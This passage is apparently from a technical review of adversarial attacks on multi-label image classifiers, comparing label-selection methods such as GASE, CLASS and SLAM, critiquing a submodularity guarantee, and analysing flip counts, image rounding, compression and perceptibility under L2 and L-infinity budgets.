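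The relation is not symmetric, since attacking the label with logit $2x_1 - 1$ changes only the first pixel and raises the logit of $a$ by just 0.5. The entries also depend on a label's starting logit, because the same change in logit changes the confidence much less when the label is far from its threshold. So a label far below its threshold can look unrelated to the others even if its boundary is well aligned with theirs.

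Yang and colleagues describe this effect as the transfer of an attack from one label to another, and argue that more transfer makes a classifier more attackable. They also note that a classifier can consistently make opposite decisions on closely related labels. This can help the attacker too, because if two labels rarely occur together and the classifier predicts one of them, adding the other tends to remove the first, which flips both.

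### GASE: adding one label at a time

Confidence reflects the size of a logit but not the size of its gradient, so a label with a lower confidence can still be closer to its boundary. GASE, the greedy search that Yang and colleagues designed to estimate how many labels an attacker can flip, uses this ratio:

$$d_j = \frac{|z_j(x+r)|}{\|\nabla_x z_j(x+r)\|_2}$$

The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty target set $S$ and no perturbation.
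2. Compute $d_j$ at the current perturbed image for every label outside $S$.
3. Add one of the labels with the smallest ratios to $S$, chosen at random.
4. Run a targeted attack on all the labels in $S$ and keep the new perturbation $r$.
5. Return to step 2 unless $S$ contains every label or $r$ has reached the budget.

Recomputing the ratios lets the search account for what the current perturbation has already done. The table shows this search on the four labels from the two-pixel example. All four start with a logit of −1 and a confidence of 0.27, so they can't be ranked by confidence. Each entry is the ratio $d_j$, and we assume the attack in step 4 finds the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm.

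| Current image | $2x_1 - 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ (label $a$) | $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ (label $b$) | $-x_1 - x_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0) | flipped | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | flipped | flipped | 0.71 | 1.41 |

GASE starts with the label in the first column. After that step, labels $a$ and $b$ are closer and the last label is further away. If the search adds $a$ and then $b$, it ends at (1, 0) with three flips and never targets the label that conflicts with $a$.

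A plain greedy search would run a full attack for every candidate label in every round. With $m$ labels, Yang and colleagues calculate that it needs

$$(m+1)k - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1$$

attacks before it includes $k$ labels, compared with $k - 1$ for GASE. For 10 labels out of 80, that is 764 attacks against 9. The count leaves out the gradients in step 2, one for each label outside $S$. With van Thiel's step size, an attack at a budget of 0.006 takes only 15 rounds, so computing up to 80 gradients to choose the next label could take longer than the attack itself.

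Yang and colleagues compared GASE with plain greedy search and three simpler methods. Random search adds labels at random. Oblivious search measures the perturbation needed to flip each label while the others stay unchanged, then selects the labels that need the smallest perturbations, without updating its estimates. Loss-guided search changes the input in the direction that most increases the multi-label loss, without using a target set.

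The tests covered two image datasets, VOC2012 and a set of satellite pictures with 17 labels, and two other collections, one of stalking apps with 16 labels and one of proteins with 27. GASE and plain greedy search flipped significantly more labels than the other three methods, especially at small budgets. GASE did about as well as plain greedy search and sometimes better, which is possible because neither is guaranteed to find the largest set of labels.

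Loss-guided search has the same weakness as attacks that maximise BCE, because it keeps pushing labels that are already wrong. Oblivious search avoids pairs of labels that a small perturbation could flip together, because when two labels have nearly the same boundary, flipping one while holding the other fixed takes a very large perturbation.

### Does the greedy search have a guarantee?

Yang and colleagues claim that a randomised greedy search always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible value. The value of a target set $S$ is

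$$\psi(S) = |S| - g(S)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of labels in the set and $g(S)$ is the squared L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that flips them. The claim depends on $\psi$ being submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If $A$ is contained in $B$ and label $u$ is in neither, then

$$\psi(A \cup \{u\}) - \psi(A) \ \ge\ \psi(B \cup \{u\}) - \psi(B)$$

Each new label adds 1 to $|S|$, so this condition requires that adding a given label take at least as much additional perturbation when the set is larger.

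$\psi$ is not submodular, and two labels that share a boundary are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the boundary is at a distance of 0.5. The perturbation penalty in $\psi$ is then 0.25 whether the attack flips one label or both. The first label therefore adds 0.75 to $\psi$, while the second adds 1 because it needs no further perturbation. Submodularity requires that the second label add no more than the first.

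The boundaries do not have to be identical. Take two linear scores with gradients of length 1, each of which has to rise by 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Flipping both labels then costs

$$g(\{1,2\}) = \frac{2}{1+c}$$

compared with a total of 2 for the two labels separately. Submodularity requires the joint cost to be at least 2, which is true only if $c$ is zero or negative. At a cosine of 0.5, the joint cost is 1.33 and the condition fails. Positive cosines are what one would expect for absent labels that the classifier has learned to associate with each other. Yang and colleagues themselves argue that GASE benefits from such labels.

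Their formal definition of $g$ also requires all labels outside the set to keep their predictions. This strengthens the counterexample, because flipping only one of two labels that share a boundary becomes impossible, while flipping both still requires a perturbation of 0.25.

The proof replaces each score with a linear approximation and uses the fact that $-\|r\|^2$ is concave. It then cites a theorem from *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) as if concavity implied submodularity. That theorem is about choosing features for a statistical model, and it establishes only weak submodularity. If the objective is smooth and strongly concave, the gains from adding features individually must total at least a certain fraction of the gain from adding them together. Full submodularity requires that fraction to be at least 1. The sets also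 have different meanings, since a set in the theorem lists the variables that may be nonzero, while a set in GASE lists the constraints that the perturbation must satisfy.

The one-quarter figure comes from *Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints*, by Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues. Their theorem requires a submodular function that is never negative, but $\psi$ can be negative. For example, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 9 has a squared norm of 81, which exceeds the number of labels in MS-COCO. The theorem also requires the permitted sets to form a matroid, so every subset of a permitted set must also be permitted. Yang and colleagues require at least $k$ labels, so removing one can make a permitted set invalid.

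Even a valid guarantee for $\psi$ would do little to ensure many flips within a budget. Suppose the best set contains 20 labels and has a squared cost of 4, so its value is 16. A set of 10 labels with a squared cost of 6 has a value of 4, which meets the one-quarter guarantee but exceeds a squared budget of 4. The argument for using GASE therefore depends on its experimental results.

### CLASS: choosing the whole set in advance

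Van Thiel's CLASS (Classification Landscape Attentive Subset Selection) chooses its target labels before the attack, then uses MI-FGSM with BCE on those labels alone. To decide how many labels to target, he varied the number at several budgets for each of four models, always taking the labels closest to the threshold. As he added targets, the number of flips rose and then fell.

The best number of targets is larger than the number of labels that the budget can flip. At the peak, the number of flips was only about 0.6 times the number of targets on all four models, because some of the chosen labels are further from their boundaries than their confidence suggests and others conflict with each other. CLASS therefore targets 1.66 labels for every flip that the classifier's profile predicts, so it targets 20 labels if the profile predicts 12 flips. With 80 labels, the rule selects all of them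 once the profile predicts about 48 flips, and CLASS is then identical to the BCE attack.

To choose the labels, CLASS gives each candidate the score

$$S = \gamma Z + (1-\gamma) P$$

where $Z$ is the label's average correlation with the labels already in the set, $P$ is its confidence and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. $P$ has to stand for closeness to the threshold. Taken literally, the printed algorithm starts with the label with the highest confidence, which in the photograph of the person and the hydrant would be one at 99%. Van Thiel uses distance from the threshold elsewhere, so his code probably does so here too.

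The correlations also depend on which way each label has to flip. CLASS takes a label's row from the flip-up matrix if the label is absent and from the flip-down matrix if it is present. As described, this accounts for which way the attacked label flips, but not for which way the label it affects has to flip. Suppose "fork" and "knife" are both present and the attack has to remove both. Removing "fork" lowers the confidence in "knife", which helps the attack, but CLASS counts the negative entry against the pair. This probably has little effect on the results, because few labels are present in a typical image.

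Finding the set with the highest total score is an NP-hard problem, so CLASS searches only four labels ahead. At each step it takes the four best candidates, then the four best additions to each of them, and so on for four levels, which gives 256 extensions of the current set. It adds only the first label of the extension with the highest total, then repeats the search.

When $\gamma = 0$, a label's score does not depend on the other labels, so this search is unnecessary. Sorting the labels by their distance from the threshold gives the same set without a correlation matrix.

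### What CLASS gains

The table compares CLASS at $\gamma = 0$ with BCE on all labels, with SLAM, and with a random subset of labels as a control. It shows mean flips over 100 images at the three smallest budgets for each model.

| Classifier and dataset | Budget | BCE | Random subset | CLASS ($\gamma$ = 0) | SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 0.001 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| | 0.003 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
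| | 0.006 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 0.006 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| | 0.012 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| | 0.024 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 0.007 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| | 0.014 | 28.3 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 |
| | 0.028 | 52.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.011 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| | 0.023 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 18.0 |
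| | 0.046 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 24.8 | 27.7 |
| ASL, VOC2007 | 0.004 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| | 0.008 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| | 0.016 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 12.5 |

The 131% improvement in the abstract of van Thiel's study comes from the first row, where CLASS flips 5.7 more labels than BCE, a difference of about ten standard errors. The improvement falls to 53% at the next budget and to 6% at the one after, where the difference is less than one standard error.

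On this model, attacking a random subset of labels works hardly better than attacking all of them, so nearly all of the gain comes from choosing the right labels. On VOC2007, however, a random subset achieves about 60% of CLASS's gain over BCE at the smallest budget, which suggests that concentrating on fewer labels helps even if the choice is arbitrary. For Query2Label on MS-COCO, a random subset flips fewer labels than BCE at all three budgets.

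CLASS does badly against ASL on NUS-WIDE. It flips slightly more labels than BCE at the smallest budget, but 6 fewer at 0.014 and nearly 13 fewer at 0.028. Van Thiel points out that confidence is a poor guide to attackability on this model. That explains why CLASS does little better than a random subset, but not why both do so much worse than BCE.

The likely reason is that the subsets were too small. BCE flips 52 labels at a budget of 0.028. If the profile had predicted 52 flips, CLASS would have aimed at 1.66 times that many labels, or 86. The dataset has only 81, so CLASS would have targeted all of them and matched BCE. The profile must therefore have predicted fewer than about 49 flips.

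Correlation information rarely helps. Van Thiel tried values of $\gamma$ in steps of 0.05, and the only clear benefit was for Query2Label on MS-COCO. At a budget of 0.024, $\gamma = 0.05$ raised the number of flips from 30.9 to 33.7, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. This gain looks more certain than it is because he selected 0.05 as the best of many values. However, $\gamma = 0.05$ also raised the number of flips for the same model with an L2 budget of 5.6, from 40.2 to 43.9, or about three standard errors. At the two smallest budgets in either norm, correlation information makes no meaningful difference.

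The exchange of information between Query2Label's label queries may contribute to this result. Van Thiel found much stronger correlations in Query2Label than in ASL trained on the same dataset. He also notes that few labels occur together in NUS-WIDE and VOC2007. Using correlations can reduce the number of flips when they are weak. For ASL on MS-COCO at a budget of 0.001, the number drops from 10.0 at $\gamma = 0$ to 7.1 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 6.1 at $\gamma = 1$.

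### CLASS, SLAM and GASE compared

SLAM flips more labels than CLASS in most of van Thiel's results where CLASS targets a subset of labels, although he concludes that CLASS performs slightly better overall. These results cover 19 combinations of model and budget: the 15 in the table and four larger budgets for Query2Label on NUS-WIDE. SLAM flips more labels in 13 of the 19 with $\gamma = 0$, and in 12 if CLASS uses the best $\gamma$ for each model. CLASS flips more at every budget on ASL for MS-COCO and VOC2007, and SLAM flips more at every budget on both NUS-WIDE models, although a few of these leads are very small.

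Adding up the flips over all seven budgets, as van Thiel does, can hide this. For Query2Label on MS-COCO, CLASS at its best $\gamma$ totals 307.3 flips and SLAM totals 306.3. At the three smallest budgets, where CLASS selects a subset of the labels, SLAM is ahead by 2.0 flips in total. CLASS more than makes up for this at the four larger budgets, where it is the same as the BCE attack.

CLASS keeps the same targets throughout the attack. If one of them barely moves, BCE still gives it nearly full weight, while a label outside the set gets no weight even if it comes close to its threshold. SLAM's weights change as the labels move, and van Thiel attributes its lead on ASL for NUS-WIDE to this. An inaccurate profile also harms SLAM less, because it changes the weights without excluding any label.

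Misleading confidences cannot explain the whole pattern. Confidences predict attackability about equally well on ASL for MS-COCO, where CLASS does better, and on Query2Label for NUS-WIDE, where SLAM flips up to 2.8 more labels. Van Thiel did not test a combination of the two methods, such as applying the linear loss to a chosen subset of labels.

GASE also updates its choice, but after each added label rather than in each round. The table lists the practical differences.

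| Method | Preparation for each classifier | When the priorities can change | Attacks per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | profile, plus a correlation matrix if $\gamma$ > 0 | never | 1 |
| SLAM | profile | every round | 1 |
| GASE | none | after each added label | $k - 1$ before it includes $k$ labels |

There appears to be no published comparison of GASE with CLASS or SLAM. Van Thiel cites the study that introduced GASE but does not test the method. The results of the two studies cannot be compared directly, because they used different classifiers and measured the budget in different norms.

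GASE outperforms oblivious search, which, like CLASS with $\gamma = 0$, ranks the labels only once. This suggests that updating the targets is worthwhile. In feature selection, Elenberg and colleagues prove that a greedy method that re-fits the model after each choice stays within a constant factor of the best set, while their guarantee for a single initial ranking weakens as the set grows. This result supports updating the targets only by analogy, because choosing features is a different problem from choosing labels to flip.

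A fair comparison would require adapting GASE to the L-infinity norm, by dividing each logit by the L1 norm of its gradient, and giving every method the same amount of computation. At a perturbation budget of 0.048, one MI-FGSM attack takes about 123 rounds. If every attack used that budget, GASE would need nearly 4,800 rounds to include 40 labels, not counting the gradients for its ratios. In that time, an attacker could run SLAM 39 times on the same image with different settings and keep the best result.

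Later work on target selection mostly has other goals. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, use relations between labels to keep the perturbation small. They build a correlation matrix from cosine distances, and for a targeted attack they choose as the target the label most strongly correlated with the one under attack. For an untargeted attack, they choose the label with the lowest confidence. If they mean the lowest among the predicted labels, this agrees with van Thiel's finding that present labels are easier to remove the closer they are to the threshold.

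Mahmood and Elhamifar start from labels the attacker has already chosen and add the fewest others needed to make the resulting predictions consistent with each other. This can increase the number of flips, but only as far as consistency requires.

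## How many labels flip at each budget, and when does the change show?

At a budget of 8/255, where no colour value may change by more than eight grey levels, van Thiel's attacks flip almost all 80 labels of the ASL classifier on MS-COCO. Fewer labels flip for Query2Label on the same dataset, about 30 at a budget of 0.024 (six levels) and about 49 at 0.048 (twelve levels). At budgets like these, the choice of classifier affects the count far more than the choice of loss or target set, which usually changes it by only a few flips.

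### The curve for each classifier

The table gives the highest mean number of flips that BCE, SLAM or CLASS reached at each of van Thiel's seven budgets. Each budget is a percentage of the budget at which the classifier's profile levels off, and the number in brackets is the same budget in grey levels.

| Classifier and dataset | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
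| ASL, MS-COCO (80 labels) | 10.0 (0.3) | 20.4 (0.8) | 44.1 (1.5) | 70.5 (3.1) | 77.5 (4.6) | 79.3 (6.4) | 79.8 (7.9) |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO (80) | 11.2 (1.5) | 19.7 (3.1) | 33.7 (6.1) | 49.6 (12.2) | 60.0 (18.4) | 67.0 (24.5) | 70.7 (30.9) |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE (81) | 12.3 (1.8) | 31.5 (3.6) | 52.0 (7.1) | 66.1 (14.5) | 69.2 (21.9) | 68.6 (29.3) | 65.7 (36.7) |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE (81) | 11.5 (2.8) | 18.0 (5.9) | 27.7 (11.7) | 38.1 (23.7) | 43.7 (35.7) | 46.1 (47.7) | 44.7 (59.7) |
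| ASL, VOC2007 (20) | 2.4 (1.0) | 6.2 (2.1) | 13.2 (4.2) | 17.9 (8.4) | 19.3 (12.5) | 19.7 (16.7) | 19.8 (20.9) |

Interpolating between these points gives rough counts at 8/255 for the other four models. For Query2Label, about 39 labels flip on MS-COCO and 22 on NUS-WIDE. For ASL, about 54 flip on NUS-WIDE and 17 of 20 on VOC2007.

The budget that flips half the labels also varies widely. It is about 1.4 levels for ASL on MS-COCO, 3 for ASL on VOC2007, 5 for ASL on NUS-WIDE, 9 for Query2Label on MS-COCO and 29 for Query2Label on NUS-WIDE. The largest budget is about twenty times the smallest, although MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE have almost the same number of labels. The counts of flipped labels are lower bounds, so part of the difference may come from attacks that work better on some models than on others.

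The curves also differ in shape. For Query2Label on MS-COCO, each extra grey level adds fewer flips than the one before: about 7 per level over the first 1.5 levels, 2.6 per level between 6 and 12, and 0.6 per level over the last stretch. For ASL on MS-COCO under plain BCE, the curve steepens before it flattens. The count rises by 9 flips between 0.3 and 0.8 levels and by 28 between 0.8 and 1.5, which is about twice as many per level. BCE pushes most absent labels up together, so many of them probably approach the threshold at the same time and cross it within a narrow range of budgets. That would also explain why SLAM and CLASS gain so much over BCE just below that range and so little just above it.

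The number of flips in an individual image can be far from the mean. For ASL on MS-COCO at 1.5 levels, the standard deviation under BCE is 18 flips. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the images have fewer than 23 flips or more than 60. By 8 levels, the standard deviation is 0.8 because almost every label in almost every image has flipped.

Since a typical MS-COCO image has about three labels, nearly all of these flips add labels. But at 8/255, a mean of 79.8 flips leaves only 0.2 labels per image unchanged, so the attack must also remove nearly every label that ASL originally predicted.

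### Budgets too small for an image file

A change of 0.001 is 0.001 × 255 = 0.255 grey levels, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. If a clean colour value is 120, the attack can raise it to at most 120.255, and saving the image rounds it back to 120. If every clean value is a whole number of levels, the saved file is identical to the original and no label flips.

Van Thiel's smallest budget for ASL on MS-COCO is printed as 0.001 but may have been 0.00155. Rounding to whole levels would remove the attack's changes at either budget, because even the larger one moves each pixel value by only about 0.4 levels, which is less than half a level.

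CLASS's 131% gain over BCE and SLAM's 62% gain on ASL both come from this budget. The next budget, 0.003, is three quarters of a level. Rounding turns a change of that size into a whole level, which exceeds the budget, so an attacker who must stay within 0.003 cannot store any change. The smallest budget for this model that allows a stored change is 0.006, where CLASS leads BCE by 6% and SLAM leads by less than 4%, and either lead could be due to chance.

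Even the smallest budgets for the other four models exceed one level, so an attacker who has to save the image can still get SLAM's gains of 62% for Query2Label on NUS-WIDE (at 2.8 levels), 44% for ASL on NUS-WIDE and 22% for Query2Label on MS-COCO. The largest gain available to such an attacker for CLASS is about 103%, on VOC2007 with $\gamma$ = 0.5, but that is only 1.2 extra flips out of 20.

Even these counts come from images that van Thiel did not round. Rounding an image to save it can shift each pixel value by up to half a level, which is a third of a 0.006 budget but only a sixteenth of a 0.031 budget. The counts at the smallest storable budgets are therefore the least certain guide to how many labels would flip in a saved file.

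The rounding objection is weaker if the clean values are not whole levels, which can happen when software resizes a photograph to 448 by 448 and keeps the fractions. A change of 0.255 levels then makes about a quarter of the values round to an adjacent level, so the average change is still 0.255 levels. A logit adds up small contributions from 602,112 values, so much of the attack's effect could survive rounding.

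Saved images store pixel values as whole levels, so the smallest useful budget for attacking them is one level, or 0.0039. An attacker could approximate a quarter-level change to every value by changing a random quarter of the values by one level each. But this already requires a budget of one level, and with that budget, changing every value would have about four times the effect on each logit.

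JPEG compression damages a perturbation more than rounding to whole levels does. It converts each small block of the image into frequency components and rounds those, often coarsely. Song and colleagues saved adversarial images from two of their attacks, ML-CW and a ranking attack called Rank II, as PNG files, which preserve every stored value, and then converted them to JPEG. The compression partly undid the attacks, although it often failed against larger perturbations. They recommend it as a practical defence because it needs no retraining or separate detector. Van Thiel did not test compressed images, so his flip counts apply to an attacker who can deliver an image without compression.

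### Where a larger budget flips fewer labels

For ASL on NUS-WIDE, the number of labels the BCE attack flips peaks at a budget of 22 levels and then drops. The true maximum cannot fall as the budget grows. At the largest budget, 0.144, the attack flips 4.2 fewer labels per image than at its peak, so it misses at least that many possible flips, apart from sampling error.

SLAM falls by almost the same amount, from 69.2 to 65.7, so the loss function is probably not the cause. At the same time, the standard deviation between images under BCE rises from 10.3 to 13.8 flips, which suggests that some images lose many flips and others few or none.

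Both facts are consistent with clipping at the end of the attack undoing flips. Clipping affects an image more if large parts of it are close to black or white, because the attack can then push many pixel values out of range.

Van Thiel's profile for this model, which ends only at 0.144, offers a further hint. Under his 1% rule, the profile could extend that far only if the count kept rising, by roughly half a flip between 0.115 and 0.144. In the main experiment with BCE, it fell by 3.6 over that range. The trial attacks count flips while the attack is still running. If they count them before any clipping, clipping could explain the difference between the two results.

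Query2Label on NUS-WIDE has a similar but smaller drop. SLAM flips 46.1 labels at 48 levels and 44.7 at 60, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors that could be due to chance. The count for this model never gets much beyond half of the 81 labels. The attack, and not only the classifier, may be partly responsible for this limit, since MI-FGSM clearly flips fewer labels at large budgets than at smaller ones on another model.

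### When marks appear

Van Thiel ran SLAM on the photograph of the person and the fire hydrant at all seven budgets for Query2Label. The table shows the results alongside the mean over 100 images. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image distortion that compares the root mean square change with the full range from black to white, with higher values meaning less distortion. The PSNR figures assume that the attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, so the real PSNR is at least this high.

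| Budget | Grey levels | Flips in the photograph | Mean flips, 100 images | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 15 | 11.2 | 44 dB |
| 0.012 | 3.1 | 27 | 19.7 | 38 dB |
| 0.024 | 6.1 | 42 | 32.1 | 32 dB |
| 0.048 | 12.2 | 54 | 49.6 | 26 dB |
| 0.072 | 18.4 | 64 | 59.1 | 23 dB |
| 0.096 | 24.5 | 71 | 65.4 | 20 dB |
| 0.12 | 31 | 78 | 69.2 | 18 dB |

The photograph is easier to attack than average at every budget. Even at the smallest budget, SLAM flips more of its labels than MLA-LP or ML-DeepFool did. At the largest budget, SLAM flips 78 labels, as many as ML-CW, which left visible marks on the photograph.

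According to van Thiel, SLAM can produce images that nobody could tell from the original. He does not name a budget at which this stops holding, and he reports no test with viewers. His claim is most plausible for the first three budgets. Compressed photographs usually have a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB, and the perturbed images stay within that range up to a budget of 0.024. From 0.048 onward, the distortion can exceed what people are used to in compressed photographs. A pattern that lightens and darkens pixels by 12 levels is easy to see on a clear sky, though it may disappear in grass or gravel. At 0.12, the difference between two neighbouring values can grow by 61 levels, and a careful viewer would very likely notice the change.

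If visible marks appear at a perturbation budget somewhere between 0.024 and 0.048, an attack on Query2Label for MS-COCO can flip roughly 30 to 50 of the 80 labels before they show. An attack on ASL for the same dataset can flip all 80 before then.

No study of multi-label attacks appears to have tested whether people notice the changes. Song and colleagues call their changes imperceptible after comparing one photograph of a person and a bottle with two perturbed versions. *JMA* measures image quality by the root mean square change, which does not account for human perception.

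### What the two norms measure

PSNR can be misleading because it depends only on the L2 norm of the perturbation and the size of the image. In van Thiel's comparison of L2 and L-infinity attacks, the attack with an L2 budget of 9 flipped 52 labels and left clearer marks than the one with an L-infinity budget of 0.024, which flipped 42. Yet the L2 attack's root mean square change is at most 9/776, or 0.0116 (about three grey levels), so its PSNR is at least 38.7 dB. Changing every pixel value by 0.024 gives an L2 norm of 18.6 and a PSNR of 32.4 dB. Unless the L-infinity attack used less than half of its budget, the worse-looking image therefore has the higher PSNR. The root mean square change, which Song and colleagues and *JMA* use to measure perturbation size, would be misleading in the same way.

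Van Thiel attributes the difference to where each attack can use its budget. An L2 attack can change the borders and corners of an image less, since they usually contain few objects, and change the regions that determine the labels more. An L2 budget of 9 changes each affected colour value by about 9 levels if it is spread evenly over a tenth of the values, and by about 30 if it is spread over a hundredth. An L-infinity attack gains nothing by leaving a corner unchanged, because doing so does not allow it to change the middle more.

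This freedom makes the L2 attack much stronger for its average perturbation size. The table gives the mean number of labels SLAM flips for Query2Label on MS-COCO under the L2 budgets.

| L2 budget | Root mean square change, grey levels | Mean flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 13.9 |
| 2.8 | 0.9 | 25.0 |
| 5.6 | 1.8 | 41.6 |
| 8.4 | 2.8 | 50.3 |
| 11.2 | 3.7 | 55.7 |
| 14.0 | 4.6 | 56.5 |

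SLAM needs an L-infinity limit of 12 levels to flip 50 labels. The L2 attack flips 50 with a root mean square change of less than 3 levels, though some values may change by far more than 12.

To make his comparison fair, van Thiel chose an L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity cube. For an image with $N$ colour values, this sets the radius to

$$\rho \approx \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi e}}$$

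For 602,112 values, $\rho$ is about 376 times $\epsilon$, so a budget of 0.024 corresponds to a radius of 9. However, matching the volumes does little to make the budgets comparable in so many dimensions, because the cube and the ball hardly overlap. A random point in the cube has an L2 norm of about 10.7, which puts it outside the ball. A random point in the ball changes about 4% of the values (some 23,000) by more than 0.024, which puts it outside the cube. The attacks also do not pick points at random. The L-infinity attack pushes values toward the corners of the cube, where the L2 norm is about twice the radius of the ball.

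When the L2 and L-infinity balls have equal volume, the average advantage of the L2 attack is also larger than its advantage on the single image. An L2 radius of 8.4 corresponds to an L-infinity budget of about 0.022. SLAM flips 50.3 labels on average at that radius but only 32.1 at the slightly larger L-infinity budget of 0.024.

A small enough L-infinity norm guarantees that nobody will notice the change. If no colour value changes by more than one level, the change is invisible under ordinary viewing, whatever its pattern. An L2 norm guarantees this only if it is tiny, because an L2 budget of 1 lets the attack turn one colour value from black to full brightness. A large value of either norm does not guarantee that people will notice. Brightening a whole photograph by eight levels gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 24, but few people would suspect an attack.

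The L2 and L-infinity norms also don't depend on where a perturbation is in the image. Moving it from a patch of gravel to a patch of clear sky would change neither norm, but people would be much more likely to notice it.

### Showing many labels, or hiding them all

Liu and colleagues measured how often an attack can make a classifier predict a given number of labels. They tested nine attacks on two classifiers, ML-LIW and ML-GCN, each trained on four datasets. ML-LIW is the Inception v3 network with sigmoids that Song and colleagues had attacked. ML-GCN uses a graph of which labels occur together to produce a separate classifier for each label.

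Each combination was tested on up to 1,000 images for which the classifier had every label right, or 200 for the slow MLA-LP. Every attack tried to make the classifier predict every label. The success levels were 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on, up to the full list of labels, and an attack succeeded at a level if the classifier predicted at least that many labels. The table gives the success rates for MS-COCO.

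| Attack | ML-GCN: 5 labels | 33 | 65 | all 80 | ML-LIW: 5 labels | 33 | 65 | all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGM (one step, L2) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BIM (iterative FGSM) | 100% | 100% | 96% | 63% | 100% | 99% | 88% | 0% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 99% | 68% | 100% | 99% | 88% | 0% |
| SLIDE (sparse PGD) | 100% | 98% | 70% | 11% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 0% |
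| MI-FGSM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ML-DeepFool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-CW | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MLA-LP | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MI-FGSM and ML-CW do best on this dataset and on most of the others. On ML-GCN for NUS-WIDE, they are the only attacks that ever flip all 81 labels, with success rates of 83% and 99%.

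This ranking does not compare the attacks at equal budgets. BIM and PGD take 40 steps of 0.002, so they can change a value by at most 0.08, or about 20 levels, not counting PGD's random start. MI-FGSM also takes 40 steps, but each is 0.01, so it could change a value by up to 0.4 if nothing else limited it. Liu and colleagues chose that step size because MI-FGSM worked best with it. MI-FGSM's lead over BIM may therefore come from the larger perturbation rather than from momentum.

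The two one-step attacks are a more extreme case of a larger budget doing less. FGSM moved every value by 0.3, or about 77 levels. FGM's step had an L2 norm of 1, a root mean square change of about a third of a level. On ML-GCN for MS-COCO, the tiny FGM step brought the prediction to two labels in 53% of images, and the enormous FGSM step in only 4%. A gradient computed at the original image is a poor guide to what happens 77 levels away. On ML-LIW for the same dataset, however, FGSM did better than FGM, with 99% against 74%. (In their text, Liu and colleagues assign these FGSM results to NUS-WIDE, but their table lists them under MS-COCO.)

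PGD's result can be roughly compared with van Thiel's curves. With at most about 20 levels, PGD made ML-GCN predict at least 65 of the 80 labels in 99% of images. On Query2Label, an average of 60 labels flip at 18 levels, and on ASL nearly all flip at 8. The two studies used different images, though. Images on which a classifier gets every label right tend to be simple, and the MS-COCO images in the later study had only 1.6 labels on average.

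ML-LIW never predicted all 80 labels on MS-COCO, although ML-CW reached 65 on every image. ML-CW doesn't limit the size of its perturbation, so size is unlikely to be the obstacle. ML-LIW may have learned a few rare labels so badly that it almost never predicts them, which would make every attack fail at 80. The measure also counts 79 labels out of 80 as a failure, so an attack with a 0% success rate may still have flipped nearly every label.

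On the smaller VOC datasets, which have 20 labels, the outcome depends heavily on the model. Five of the iterative attacks make ML-GCN predict all 20 labels for at least 92% of images on both datasets. Against ML-LIW, ML-CW achieves this for 45% of images on VOC2007 and 42% on VOC2012, while MI-FGSM achieves it for 1% on VOC2007 and 97% on VOC2012.

The opposite goal is to make the classifier predict no labels. *Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced this as a separate type of attack. *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later tested it with eight attacks that do not use gradients. Most of them hid all labels on more than 60% of images for ML-GCN and more than 30% for ML-LIW. The same attacks were not effective at inverting every label.

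These rates do not show whether adding or removing labels is easier. In Liu and colleagues' MS-COCO images, hiding all the labels in an image takes one or two flips, while making every possible label appear takes 78 or 79. Even for similar numbers of flips, their success rates are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because only Liu and colleagues' attacks could use gradients.

In the photograph of the person and the hydrant, the three minimum-norm attacks tried to remove the 4 predicted labels and add the 76 others at the same time, so removal and addition can be compared directly. ML-DeepFool removed all 4 and added 4. MLA-LP removed 2 and added 10, leaving "person" almost unchanged at 98%. ML-CW removed all 4 and added 74. Each attack removed a larger share of the predicted labels than it added of the others. One image is weak evidence, especially since two of the predicted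 labels, "umbrella" and "car", were false and had lower confidence than the true ones.

### Newer classifiers

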